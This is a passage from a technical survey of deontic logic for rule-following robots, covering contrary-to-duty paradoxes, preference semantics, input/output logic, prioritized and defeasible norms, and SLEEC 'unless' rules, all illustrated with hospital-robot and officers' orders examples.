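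Of their three versions, Furbach and colleagues favour the one that gives every conditional narrow scope, which is consistent. They point out that if someone steals in the actual world, he is punished in the ideal one. But sentence 1 also holds, so in the ideal world he is punished without having stolen anything. McNamara and Prakken report a similar "pragmatic oddity" in Chisholm's example, where Jones ought both to help his neighbours and to tell them he is not coming.

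A theorem prover can detect both kinds of failure. Furbach and colleagues' prover, Hyper, finds the contradiction in the mixed version directly. To test whether a sentence is redundant, one replaces it with its negation and checks whether the result is contradictory. A hospital could run the same test on each new rule it adds to its code. But Chisholm's puzzle shows that a rule can come out as redundant only because of how someone formalised it, so the result needs careful interpretation.

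### Two kinds of detachment

The contradiction in the mixed version comes from combining two ways of getting an unconditional duty out of a conditional one:

- Factual detachment: from the fact that p, and "if p, then q is obligatory", infer Ob q.
- Deontic detachment: from Ob p, and "if p, then q is obligatory", infer Ob q.

Narrow scope supports only factual detachment, and wide scope supports only deontic detachment. The mixed version writes one conditional in each form, so it supports both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* explains that the problem is not specific to the arrow. Under any reading of "if" that allows both inferences without restriction, the thief ought to be punished and also ought not to be.

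Logicians therefore tended to keep only one kind of detachment. Those who kept factual detachment replaced the arrow with a stronger conditional, usually of the kind Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis made famous, and left an ordinary Ob in the second half. They held that a duty derived from another duty applies only in ideal circumstances. Suppose Jones ought to go, and ought to announce his visit if he goes. If he is not going, those two duties do not settle what he should tell anyone.

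Forrester's gentle murderer example (1984) is difficult for this view. Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her he ought to do it gently, and he is going to kill her. Factual detachment gives him a duty to kill her gently. Killing her gently entails killing her, so standard deontic logic also gives him a duty to kill her, which contradicts the first norm. Even without that last step, it is hard to accept that Smith can acquire a duty to do something terrible because he is about to do something slightly worse that he could still avoid. The same problem would arise for a robot whose planner predicted that it would break a rule.

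Those who kept deontic detachment treated conditional obligation as a single unit, Ob(q | p), that does not break down into an "if" and an Ob. Loewer and Belzer concluded in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that each kind of conditional operator captures only part of what "ought" means.

### Ranking the worlds

The best-known account of the two-place operator goes back to Bengt Hansson in 1969. Hansson ranks worlds from better to worse, whereas standard deontic logic only divides them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Ob(q | p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. Plain Ob q means Ob(q | ⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth, so it is true when q holds in all the best worlds overall.

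Here is a ranking that fits the theft example:

| Rank | He steals | He is punished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 (worst) | yes | no |

He does not steal in the best world, so Ob ¬steal is true. In the best world with a theft, at rank 3, he is punished, so Ob(punish | steal) is true. In the best world without one, at rank 1, he is not punished, so Ob(¬punish | ¬steal) is true. All of this is consistent with the fact that he steals. The conditionals are also independent, since swapping ranks 3 and 4 makes only Ob(punish | steal) false, and swapping ranks 1 and 2 makes only Ob(¬punish | ¬steal) false. The gentle murderer poses no problem either, because the best worlds contain no killing and the best worlds with a killing contain a gentle one.

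The operator also solves the earlier problems with codes. Ob(term | J) concerns the best worlds where J is in force, whether or not J is in force now. This formula can be true under O* while Ob(¬term | J) is false, so the manager's question has a sensible answer. The operator also allows exceptions, because the best worlds where O is in force and a doctor is examining H2 need not be among the best worlds where O is in force. So Ob(¬delay | O) and Ob(delay | O ∧ exam) can both be true.

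However, the ranking must then measure compliance with whichever code is in force. Among the worlds where J is in force, those where R1 ends the life support must rank highest, even though Bringsjord and colleagues grade that outcome as very bad. The ranking also compares worlds under different codes. If O* is in force in all the best worlds overall, then O* ought to be in force. A drafter who doesn't want to take a position on whether it ought to be must let worlds under several codes tie for best.

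Parent and Benzmüller (2024) explain in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* that "best" can also mean two things. A p-world is maximal if no p-world is strictly better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every p-world. The difference matters when the ranking leaves some worlds incomparable. Suppose there are only two p-worlds and neither is at least as good as the other. If "best" means maximal, both are best, so whatever is true in both is obligatory given p. If "best" means optimal, there are no best p-worlds, so everything is obligatory given p.

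Parent and Benzmüller implement a family of these logics in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The weakest, E, has the axiom Ob(p | p), which makes theft obligatory given theft. The axiom is harmless as a description of the best worlds where theft occurs, but a program should not treat it as an instruction. A stronger system, F, rules out conflicting obligations under any condition that could hold. The strongest, G, restores some strengthening of conditions. If q is obligatory given p, and r is permitted given p, then q is obligatory given both p and r. For example, if R2 must sign the record and may take the lift under O, it must also sign when it takes the lift under O.

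### What the robot should do now

Factual detachment fails in this semantics. Suppose he has stolen. Ob(punish | steal) is true, but Ob punish is false, because he is not punished in the best world overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the central challenge for this approach is to explain what conditional obligations are for if we can never detach them.

A common answer is to allow factual detachment only when p is settled, meaning nothing can now change it. This restricted version already follows from the axioms of E. If every world under consideration contains the theft, then the best worlds overall are the best worlds with the theft, and the thief is punished in them.

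But this loses the original prohibition. All the best worlds now contain the theft, so Ob ¬steal is false and Ob steal is true. The program can work out what to do next, but it can't report a violation because it no longer has the norm that was broken. It can instead keep the full ranking and condition on everything already settled. The robot then evaluates Ob(q | facts) to decide what to do now, and compares the facts with Ob ¬steal to check whether something has gone wrong. The facts must not include its own future choices, or the gentle murderer's duty returns.

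### Other replies

Some logicians use two kinds of "ought". In a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) summarises, one operator expresses what should ideally be the case and the other what should be the case once a violation has occurred. The thief's obligation not to steal is of the first kind, called primary, and the obligation to punish him is of the second, called actual. McNamara and Prakken object that this distinction does not fit the gentle murderer, since Smith's obligation not to kill his mother is hardly a mere ideal.

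Others separate the duties by time, treating deontic detachment as valid until the violation is settled and factual detachment as valid afterwards. This works for the theft, because punishment comes later, but not for Jones, who would normally phone his neighbours before setting out, while he could still go. The logicians Carmo and Jones therefore also treated what an agent has decided to do as settled.

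Neither time nor agency can fully explain the puzzle, because it also arises without them. In an example adapted from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, there ought to be no dogs in a neighbourhood. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs, but if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs. There are dogs. Nobody acts in this example, and all of these statements hold at the same time.

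Another reply makes deontic detachment defeasible, so that it holds unless there is evidence of a violation. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) takes a similar approach, requiring any derived obligation to be consistent with the facts assumed in deriving it. In its example, a manager ought to review a budget, ought to submit it if she reviews it, and ought not to submit it if she does not review it. If we assume that she does not review the budget, we can derive that she ought not to submit it. We can still derive her duty to review it if we reason without that assumption.

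*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) translates norms into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which constraints eliminate unwanted solutions. Both "p → Ob q" and "Ob(p → q)" become a constraint against solutions where p holds and q does not. The only difference is whether p is evaluated in the current world or in the acceptable ones. Such a constraint excludes violations instead of recording them. If "he does not steal" is a constraint and "he steals" is a fact, the program has no solution. It must therefore be able to switch norms off, and Gupta and colleagues allow this by letting a program include or exclude norms selectively.

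### One ranking for what is good and another for what is normal

The ranked worlds also have a problem with exceptions. Ordinary rules apply widely by default, so if R2 must not delay the medication, it must not delay it on rainy days either, unless another rule makes an exception. But in Hansson's semantics, Ob(¬delay | rain) does not follow from Ob ¬delay. Allowing this inference for every condition would rule out exceptions, but never allowing it makes general rules nearly useless.

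John Horty found a second problem. If Ob ¬delay and Ob(delay | exam) are both true, then so is Ob ¬exam. If a doctor were examining H2 in one of the best worlds overall, that world would also be one of the best examination worlds, so R2 would delay in it. But Ob ¬delay rules out delay in the best worlds. As with wide scope, the exception itself becomes forbidden. In Horty's example, a rule against eating with one's fingers has an exception for asparagus, and it follows that you ought not to be served asparagus.

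Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, responds by ranking worlds twice, once by how good they are and once by how normal they are. The construction has three parts:

- A norm overrides a more general one if their requirements conflict and its condition is compatible with obeying the general norm. "If you kill, kill gently" does not override "do not kill", because nobody who kills is obeying that norm.
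- A world violates a norm if the norm's condition holds and its requirement fails, unless the condition of an overriding norm also holds. One world is at least as good as another if every norm it violates is also violated in the other.
- Ob(q | p) is true if, among the most normal p-worlds where q holds, there is one that no most normal p-world without q can match in goodness.

Suppose R2's norms are not to delay, to delay during an examination, and to sign the record, and that normally no doctor is examining H2. The results are as one would hope:

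| Statement | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ob(sign ∣ exam) | yes | no other norm overrides the duty to sign |
| Ob(¬delay ∣ exam) | no | the exception overrides the general norm |
| Ob ¬exam | no | a world where R2 waits during an examination and signs violates nothing |
| Ob ¬delay | yes | in the most normal worlds there is no examination, so delay is a violation |

The last result depends on the assumption about what is normal. Without it, the comparison would include worlds where R2 rightly waits for the doctor, and the general duty would no longer hold. A drafter therefore has to state that exceptions are abnormal, which would be false on a ward where doctors examine H2 most evenings. The semantics also still lacks factual detachment. During an examination, Ob(delay | exam) is true but Ob delay is not, so R2 must put the facts into the condition. Parent also proves a link between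 a simpler version of this semantics and a constrained form of input/output logic.

### Storing the norms explicitly

Engesser and Ciabattoni take a simpler route in their lightweight deontic logic. It keeps the conditional norms written by the designer separate from the duties that currently follow from them. With a subscript e for "explicit", Obₑ(q | p) means that the designer has made q obligatory given p, and Foₑ(q | p) that the designer has forbidden q given p. Plain Ob q and Fo q describe the agent's present situation. To ordinary propositional logic, the system adds two axioms:

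- Obₑ(q | p) ∧ p → Ob q
- Foₑ(q | p) ∧ p → Fo q

Both are forms of factual detachment, and there is no deontic detachment. The condition p can be any formula. The content q must be a simple statement or another norm, so norms can be about other norms, but q cannot be a compound built with "not", "and" or "or". This restriction draws on the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā, which understood each command as having a single goal.

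The hospital codes are easy to write in this language. Code J becomes Obₑ(term | J), code O becomes Foₑ(delay | O), and O* consists of O* → O and Foₑ(term | O*). If O* is in force, then so is O, and both Fo term and Fo delay follow. If J is not in force, nothing follows about what J requires, because Obₑ(term | J) is a separate statement that is true only if somebody added it.

The drawback is that the logic does not work out hypothetical requirements. For example, J* → J holds, but together with Obₑ(term | J) it does not entail Obₑ(term | J*). The robot can find out that J* would require ending life support only by assuming J* and seeing what follows. Even Obₑ(q | p ∧ r) and Obₑ(q | r ∧ p) are different items, although they produce the same duty whenever p and r hold.

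In the theft example, the premises are Fo steal, steal, Obₑ(punish | steal) and Foₑ(punish | ¬steal). They yield Ob punish but no prohibition on punishing. No premise follows from the others. Fo steal still holds, so a program can report the violation.

The logic handles exceptions less well. An explicit norm does not imply a version of itself with an extra condition, but its duty still follows whenever the original condition holds, whatever else is true. If the code contains Foₑ(delay | O) and Obₑ(delay | exam), then R2 is both forbidden and obliged to delay during an examination under O. Because the logic has no axiom D, this dilemma does not produce a contradiction, but the logic does not determine which norm takes priority. Engesser and Ciabattoni leave that to a separate step that chooses the act with the smallest weighted violations. Without axiom D, a consistency check will not expose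 conflicting rules, so a program must look specifically for acts that are both obligatory and forbidden.

An extended version of the logic also allows conditions about beliefs. Engesser and Ciabattoni's example is a self-driving car that may need to move right for an emergency vehicle when there might be a cyclist on that side. If the car has no information about a cyclist, the rule "Do not move right if you believe a cyclist is there" permits it to move, while "Do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist" forbids it. A hospital robot with imperfect sensors needs the same distinction.

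The main advantage of the lightweight logic is computational. To check whether a formula is satisfiable, one adds the matching detachment axiom for each explicit norm in it and runs an ordinary propositional solver on the result. Satisfiability is NP-complete and validity is co-NP-complete, as in propositional logic. The agency logic behind the original hospital example is far harder in the worst case. Engesser and Ciabattoni conjecture that satisfiability for the version with beliefs is PSPACE-complete, which would probably make it harder than for the version without them.

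Allowing only simple contents makes this possible and also blocks Ross's paradox, since "it is obligatory to deliver the medicine or pour it down the sink" is not a formula of the language. But the restriction also excludes some reasonable rules. Suppose R2 must give H2 the drug by mouth or by drip, and a doctor then forbids giving it by mouth. In standard deontic logic, it follows that R2 must use the drip. In the lightweight logic, the designer can make a single statement, "R2 gives the drug", obligatory, but no duty to use the drip follows when the other method is forbidden. Duties that come as a pair are easier, because the designer can write Ob p ∧ Ob q instead of Ob(p ∧ q). For a duty that leaves the robot a choice, the designer has to write a separate rule for each case in which one of the options is unavailable.

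## How are exceptions and conflicts between rules settled?

When one rule requires R2 to give H2 the drug and another requires it to wait for the doctor, R2 needs a way to choose between them. Some methods look for the largest sets of rules that R2 can follow together. Others compare the rules' ranks, and still others write each exception into the rule it limits.

### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic writes the norm "if a, then it ought to be that x" as a pair (a, x). A small code for R2 could contain four pairs:

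1. (pain, drug): if H2 is in pain, R2 must give the drug.
2. (exam, ¬drug): if a doctor is examining H2, R2 must not give the drug.
3. (drug, log): if R2 gives the drug, it must log the dose.
4. (¬drug, nurse): if R2 does not give the drug, it must alert a nurse.

Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, sets out four ways to compute obligations from a code N and a set of facts A. The simplest has three steps:

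- Work out everything that follows from the facts by ordinary logic, written Cn(A).
- Collect the second half of every pair whose first half is among the results.
- Add everything that follows from what was collected.

In symbols, out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))). If the only fact is that H2 is in pain, the output is "drug" and its logical consequences.

The facts themselves do not pass into the output, so it does not become obligatory that H2 is in pain. For the same reason, a violation does not cause a contradiction. Suppose H2 is in pain and R2 does not give the drug. The output then contains "drug" and "nurse", but "drug" is an obligation and "¬drug" is a fact, so a program can find the violation by comparing the two. If the rule were an ordinary implication, pain → drug, it would contradict the facts.

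Makinson and van der Torre defined three stronger operations as well. Basic output adds reasoning by cases. It considers every complete description V of the situation that agrees with the facts, computes the output for each, and keeps only what they have in common:

out₂(N, A) = ⋂ {Cn(N(V)) : V ⊇ A, V complete}

Reusable output, out₃, treats each new obligation as a further fact and runs the norms again, which amounts to deontic detachment. Basic reusable output, out₄, does both. The four operations give different results for R2's code:

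| Operation | Output if H2 is in pain | Output if there are no facts |
|---|---|---|
| out₁ (simple-minded) | drug | nothing |
| out₂ (basic) | drug; log or nurse | log or nurse |
| out₃ (reusable) | drug; log | nothing |
| out₄ (basic reusable) | drug; log | log or nurse |

"Log or nurse" appears even without any facts because R2 will either give the drug or not, and it must log the dose if it does and alert a nurse if it doesn't.

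One can also describe the operations by rules for deriving new pairs from old ones. *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (2024) lists four for basic output, along with a trivial pair for logical truths:

- Strengthening the input (SI): from (a, x), derive (b, x) if b implies a.
- Weakening the output (WO): from (a, x), derive (a, y) if x implies y.
- AND: from (a, x) and (a, y), derive (a, x ∧ y).
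- OR: from (a, x) and (b, x), derive (a ∨ b, x).

Simple-minded output does without OR. The reusable operations add cumulative transitivity (CT), which derives (a, y) from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y).

The duty to log follows from H2's pain by strengthening (drug, log) to (pain ∧ drug, log), which CT combines with (pain, drug) to give (pain, log). For the entry "log or nurse", WO turns rules 3 and 4 into (drug, log ∨ nurse) and (¬drug, log ∨ nurse), and OR combines these into a norm whose condition always holds.

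WO and SI each bring back a familiar problem. WO yields Ross's paradox, since (pain, drug ∨ sink) follows from (pain, drug). Under SI, a further condition can never cancel a duty, so rule 1 still applies during an examination and the output contains both "drug" and "¬drug".

### Keeping only norms that fit together

Reusing outputs as facts can lead to a contradiction even without an examination. Suppose H2 is in pain but the drug cabinet is empty, so the facts are "pain" and "¬drug". Rule 1 outputs "drug", and reusable output adds it to the facts, which then contradict each other. Everything follows from a contradiction, so every act becomes obligatory.

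Makinson and van der Torre's constrained output avoids this by leaving out norms. The programmer supplies a set of constraints C, usually the facts that nobody can change any more. The program then looks for maximal sets of norms whose output is consistent with C. A set is maximal if adding any other norm from the code would make the output inconsistent with C.

When the cabinet is empty, the only such set is rules 2, 3 and 4. Its output is that R2 must alert a nurse, which is the right instruction. Steen points out that the output omits any duty the facts already violate, although in principle that duty is still in force. R2 can recover it by also running simple-minded output without constraints.

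When H2 is in pain and a doctor is examining H2, two maximal sets exist:

| Norms kept | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 4 | give the drug, log the dose |
| 2, 3 and 4 | do not give the drug, alert a nurse |

There are two standard ways to combine the sets. Skeptical output keeps only what both sets yield, so R2 must either give the drug and log it, or withhold it and alert a nurse. Credulous output accepts anything that at least one set yields, so giving the drug and withholding it both count as obligatory. A robot that picked freely from these duties could give the drug and then falsely alert a nurse that it had not.

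Neither result reflects the managers' intention that rule 2 should be an exception to rule 1. The logic has no built-in preference for the more specific rule, and in any case neither "pain" nor "exam" is more specific than the other, so the managers have to rank the rules. Steen describes a refinement by Parent in which the program extends a ranking of norms to sets of norms and uses only the best of the maximal sets. The two sets here differ only in whether they contain rule 1 or rule 2, so ranking rule 2 higher selects the set with rule 2, and R2 withholds the drug and alerts a nurse.

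### What the computation costs

Deciding whether a given act is obligatory is coNP-complete for all four unconstrained operations, as is deciding validity in propositional logic. Steen cites Sun and Robaldo (2017) for three of the operations and Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023) for reusable output.

Constrained output is harder. Sun and Robaldo found that the credulous version is NP^NP-complete and the skeptical version is coNP^NP-complete. These classes are one level above NP and coNP. Roughly, the program has to search through sets of norms, and checking even one set can require solving a hard logical problem.

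Steen addresses a slightly different task. A robot entering a new situation has no list yet of which acts to check, and a guessed list could omit an important duty. His program, *rio*, therefore computes a finite list of formulas from which all the current obligations follow. To do this, it runs a series of SAT checks, which test whether a set of propositional formulas can all be true together. Very efficient solvers exist for these checks.

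Simple-minded output needs only one SAT question per norm. For reusable output, the program repeats these questions until no new norm applies. Given R2's code and the fact that H2 is in pain, the program finds rule 1 in the first round and adds "drug", finds rule 3 in the second and adds "log", and finds nothing in the third. The number of questions for reusable output grows at most with the square of the number of norms, while basic output can require exponentially many.

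For constrained output, a straightforward version of the program starts with the whole code of conduct and removes one norm at a time until the output is consistent, so in the worst case it checks every subset of the norms. Twenty norms have about a million subsets, and forty have about a trillion. Steen mentions better search techniques, but they do not improve the worst case. A hospital would benefit from removing as many conflicts as possible while drafting its code, so that the robot has fewer to resolve on the ward.

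### Three officers and a window

A ranking does not always settle a conflict, because there are several reasonable ways to apply one. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, illustrate this with a well-known puzzle. Corporal O'Reilly is under the command of a Captain, a Major and a Colonel, in ascending order of rank:

- The Captain, who dislikes the cold, orders that the heat be on during the winter: (winter, heat).
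- The Major, who wants to save energy, orders that the window stay shut during the winter: (winter, ¬open).
- The Colonel, who dislikes being too warm, orders that the window be open whenever the heat is on: (heat, open).

In winter, O'Reilly can obey any two of the orders but not all three. Constrained output with reuse therefore finds three maximal sets of orders, each leaving out one officer's order. Liao and colleagues compare three published procedures, and each one picks a different set.

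*Greedy* repeatedly applies the highest-ranked order whose condition already holds and that does not conflict with earlier results. At the start, only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply, because nothing yet requires the heat to be on. The Major ranks higher, so the window must stay shut. The Captain's order then requires the heat to be on. The Colonel's order now applies as well, but the procedure skips it because it conflicts with the decision about the window. Although the Colonel is the most senior officer, his order is considered too late because it depends on the order of the Captain, the most junior.

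*Reduction* starts by guessing the final result. It takes every order whose condition would hold under that guess, drops the conditions, and runs Greedy on those orders. Reduction accepts the guess if Greedy returns it. Suppose the guess is "heat on, window open". All three orders then apply, and Greedy takes the Colonel's first, so the window must be open. Greedy skips the Major's order, which conflicts with this, and adds the Captain's, which does not, so it returns the guess. If the guess is "heat on, window shut", the same three orders apply and Greedy again returns "heat on, window open", so Reduction rejects the guess.

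*Optimization* goes through the orders from highest rank to lowest, whether or not their conditions hold yet, and keeps each one that is compatible with those already kept. It keeps the Colonel's order, which requires nothing so far, and then the Major's. Adding the Captain's order would require the heat to be on, which would create a conflict about the window, so the procedure drops it. The window must stay shut, and O'Reilly has no duty to turn on the heat.

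| Procedure | Heat | Window | Whose order gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | on | shut | the Colonel's |
| Reduction | on | open | the Major's |
| Optimization | no duty | shut | the Captain's |

Treating each chain of orders as an argument clarifies the difference between Greedy and Reduction. The argument for opening the window runs from winter to heat to open, using orders of rank 1 and then rank 3. The argument for keeping it shut uses one order of rank 2. Opening wins by 3 to 2 if an argument is as strong as its last step (the last-link principle), but keeping the window shut wins by 2 to 1 if an argument is only as strong as its weakest step (the weakest-link principle). Liao and colleagues prove that, when no two norms have the same rank, Reduction corresponds to the last-link principle and Greedy to the weakest-link principle. To reproduce Optimization, they need a further rule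 that rejects any argument relying on a norm outside the set Optimization keeps.

If rank is about authority, there is a good case for Optimization, since O'Reilly disobeys only the most junior officer. But he then ignores the order to turn on the heat, which no other officer has directly opposed. A drawback of Reduction is that it can accept more than one result. In another example from Liao and colleagues, two high-ranked norms are "if b, then c" and "if c, then b". These norms support each other once the procedure guesses b and c, but the guess ¬b is also accepted.

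All three procedures agree if the heat is already on and O'Reilly cannot turn it off. The Colonel's order then applies from the start, and because it ranks highest, the window must be open. The procedures disagree only when the heat ought to be on but is not on yet. Their disagreement is therefore partly about deontic detachment, since they give different weight to a duty that depends on another duty.

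There is no accepted standard for choosing between such procedures. In an editorial for a special issue of the *Journal of Applied Logics* (2017), Pigozzi and van der Torre write that the field has many frameworks and examples but few properties for comparing ways of detaching obligations. A hospital whose robots follow rules from several departments would need to choose a procedure itself, preferably after testing each one on cases where it knows what it wants the robots to do.

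### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible logic compares rules in pairs instead of giving each one a rank. Donald Nute developed it in the 1980s, and Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and others later extended it to obligations. A theory in defeasible deontic logic has three main parts:

- Facts, such as "H2 is in pain".
- Defeasible rules, written with a double arrow, such as pain ⇒ Ob drug.
- A superiority relation, which states for particular pairs of rules which one wins if they conflict.

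To prove Ob x, a program does the following:

1. It looks for an applicable rule with the conclusion Ob x. A rule is applicable if the program has proved all its conditions.
2. It lists every rule with the opposite conclusion, Ob ¬x.
3. For each rule on the list, it must either show that the rule is not applicable, by showing that one of its conditions has no proof, or find an applicable rule for Ob x that is superior to it.

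The program proves Ob x if and only if it shows that every opposing rule on the list is defeated.

Suppose the managers decide that R2 should wait during an examination, unless the doctor asks for the drug. This is an exception to an exception:

- Pain rule: pain ⇒ Ob drug
- Exam rule: exam ⇒ Ob ¬drug
- Request rule: exam, request ⇒ Ob drug

The exam rule is superior to the pain rule, and the request rule is superior to the exam rule.

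| Facts | Can R2 prove Ob drug? | Can R2 prove Ob ¬drug? |
|---|---|---|
| pain | Yes. No opposing rule is applicable. | No. The exam rule is not applicable. |
| pain, exam | No. No applicable rule beats the exam rule. | Yes. The exam rule beats the pain rule, and the request rule is not applicable. |
| pain, exam, request | Yes. The request rule beats the exam rule. | No. Nothing beats the request rule. |

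Different rules for the same conclusion can defeat different opposing rules, so the rule that supports the conclusion in step 1 need not defeat them all. Suppose another rule forbids R2 to give drugs during quiet hours, and the pain rule is superior to it. If the doctor asks for the drug during quiet hours and H2 is in pain, the request rule defeats the exam rule and the pain rule defeats the quiet-hours rule. Neither defeats both, but together they establish that R2 must give the drug.

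If the managers forget to say whether the exam rule beats the pain rule, R2 cannot prove either duty during an ordinary examination. Defeasible logic is therefore more cautious than skeptical input/output logic, which would still require R2 either to give the drug and log it or to withhold it and alert a nurse. It is also easier to compute. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a program can draw all the conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory in time proportional to its size. This speed comes partly from limiting conditions to lists of simple statements and leaving out reasoning by cases. As a result, R2 could not conclude that it must either log a dose or alert a nurse until it knew which case it was in.

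Defeasible deontic logic also requires the drafter of the officers' orders to specify whether a condition is a fact, such as "the heat is on", or an obligation, such as "the heat ought to be on". If the Colonel's rule has the fact as its condition, it does not apply while the heat is off, and O'Reilly ought to turn on the heat and keep the window shut. If the condition is the obligation, the Colonel's rule applies as soon as the Captain's order does and overrides the Major's, so O'Reilly ought to open the window. The first result matches Greedy and the second matches Reduction, but here the choice is visible in the rule.

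### Rules with "unless"

Few nurses or lawyers would write a superiority relation, but most people can state an exception using "unless". In 2022, Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for drafting rules with "unless" clauses, called SLEEC rules (for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural"). Philosophers, lawyers and other experts start from general principles and a robot's capabilities, draft a rule, look for conflicts, and revise the rule until no conflicts remain.

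The standard example is a nursing home robot that a user asks to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. But if the undressed user is highly distressed, the robot should open them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate such sentences into ordinary propositional logic. They begin with the meaning of "unless". It is tempting to read "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" as also saying that she does not attend if she is in Rome. But one can add, without contradiction, that in Rome she may still attend remotely. The sentence therefore only says that she attends if she is not in Rome. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they define:

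- "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ.
- "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" as (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ).

A full SLEEC rule has the form "if C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂", and so on. Troquard and colleagues treat everything after each "unless" as nested inside the exception before it. A rule with two exceptions becomes three conditionals:

- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

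For the curtains, this gives:

- asks ∧ dressed → open
- asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep closed ∧ explain
- asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

On the right-hand side, "open" stands for the obligation to open the curtains, so the logic needs no separate operator for obligation. At most one of the three conditions can hold at a time, so the parts of a rule never conflict and the logic needs no superiority relation. The size of a rule's translation grows only with the square of the rule's length, and any SAT solver can reason with the result.

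The nesting can be dangerous, however. One example is the rule "If H2 is in pain, R2 gives the drug, unless a doctor is examining H2, in which case R2 waits, unless H2 is allergic to the drug, in which case R2 alerts a nurse". Its first conditional is pain ∧ ¬exam → drug. The allergy matters only during an examination, so if no doctor is examining H2, R2 must give the drug even to an allergic patient. Troquard and colleagues mention another bracketing, in which each new exception limits everything before it. R2 would then alert a nurse about the allergy whether or not a doctor was examining H2. In the curtains example, both versions give the same duties in every situation, so testing the translation on it would not reveal the difference.

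Missing information can also change the result. Troquard and colleagues implement the curtains rule in propositional logic and in two logic programming languages, Prolog and answer set programming. If a robot using the propositional version cannot tell whether the user is dressed or distressed, it can derive only that it must either open the curtains, or keep them closed and explain. The logic programs treat whatever they cannot establish as false, so they would treat the user as undressed and not distressed, and keep the curtains closed. This is a sensible precaution for curtains, but a program that applied the allergy rule in the same way would treat a patient with no allergy record as having no allergy.

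The translation of SLEEC rules uses independent symbols for the duty to open the curtains and the duty not to open them. A consistency check therefore misses such conflicts between separate rules unless the programmer adds that the two duties exclude each other. Consistency checks also miss such conflicts in Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic.

Troquard and colleagues show that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, even when every condition and duty is a simple statement or its negation. SLEEC rules are therefore in the same complexity class as unconstrained input/output logic. The problem becomes tractable under strong restrictions, such as when every condition is a negated statement and every duty is an unnegated one.

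### Norms that carry their own exceptions

In *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini attach exceptions to individual norms, much as SLEEC rules do, but their exceptions can depend on what the robot can and cannot derive. Each norm has a condition, a conclusion and a list of constraints that can block it. Constrained input/output logic, by contrast, applies one set of constraints to the whole code.

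Their system also handles uncertain facts. In one example, the default assumption is that an adult such as Mary has a job, unless she is a university student. If she has a job, she ought to file an income-tax form, and if she is a student, she ought to pay tuition. If we know only that Mary is an adult, we can derive that she ought to file the form. If we then learn that she is a student, we can derive that she ought to pay tuition, but no longer that she ought to file the form. The duty to file lapses because the assumption that she has a job no longer holds, not because another norm overrides it.

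Each step of a proof in *A logic for default deontic reasoning* includes a record of what must and must not follow from the assumptions. A derivation that violates these conditions is not a proof, even if each step looks correct on its own. The record would also help someone check a robot's decision, because it lists the exceptions the robot had to rule out.

Piazza and Sabatini compare norms in pairs. When a general norm conflicts with a more specific one, they add the specific norm's condition to the general norm's constraints. In their example, one ought not to kill a dog, but one ought to kill it if it is gravely attacking a child, so the general norm gains the constraint "unless the dog is attacking a child".

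This editing step is essential because adding a norm provably never removes an obligation that was already derivable. The logic is credulous, meaning that an obligation is derivable if it belongs to at least one maximal, consistent way of applying the norms. If the managers add the exam rule to R2's code without editing the pain rule, R2 can therefore still derive a duty to give the drug during an examination, alongside a duty to withhold it. These duties belong to different ways of applying the code, so R2 would have to choose one way and keep to it. Otherwise, it might log a dose that it had decided not to give.

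## Is whatever a code does not forbid permitted?

Priorities and exceptions help when several rules apply to the same act, but code O has no rule about robot R1 ending H1's life support. Its only rule requires R2 not to delay H2's medication. Whether R1 may end the life support therefore depends on what the absence of a rule implies.

### R1 under code O

R1 may do something if it has no duty not to do it, so Pe₁ p is short for ¬Ob₁ ¬p. By axiom D, R1 cannot have both a duty to end the life support and a duty not to end it. At least one of these statements is therefore true:

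- Pe₁ term: R1 may end the life support.
- Pe₁ ¬term: R1 may refrain from ending it.

But R1 cannot prove either of them. To show this, one needs a countermodel for each, in which all the premises hold and the statement is false. Take four worlds, one for each combination of what the two robots do. Suppose that O is in force and the other three codes are not, and that R2's ideal worlds are the two where it gives the medication. The rule in O then holds, and so do the rules of the other codes, because their conditions are false. None of this restricts R1's ideal worlds, so there are three possibilities:

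| R1's ideal worlds | May R1 end the life support? | May R1 refrain? |
|---|---|---|
| the two where R1 keeps H1 on life support | no | yes |
| the two where R1 ends the life support | yes | no |
| all four | yes | yes |

The first row is a countermodel to Pe₁ term, and the second is a countermodel to Pe₁ ¬term. A row with two "no" entries would leave R1 with no ideal worlds, which axiom D excludes.

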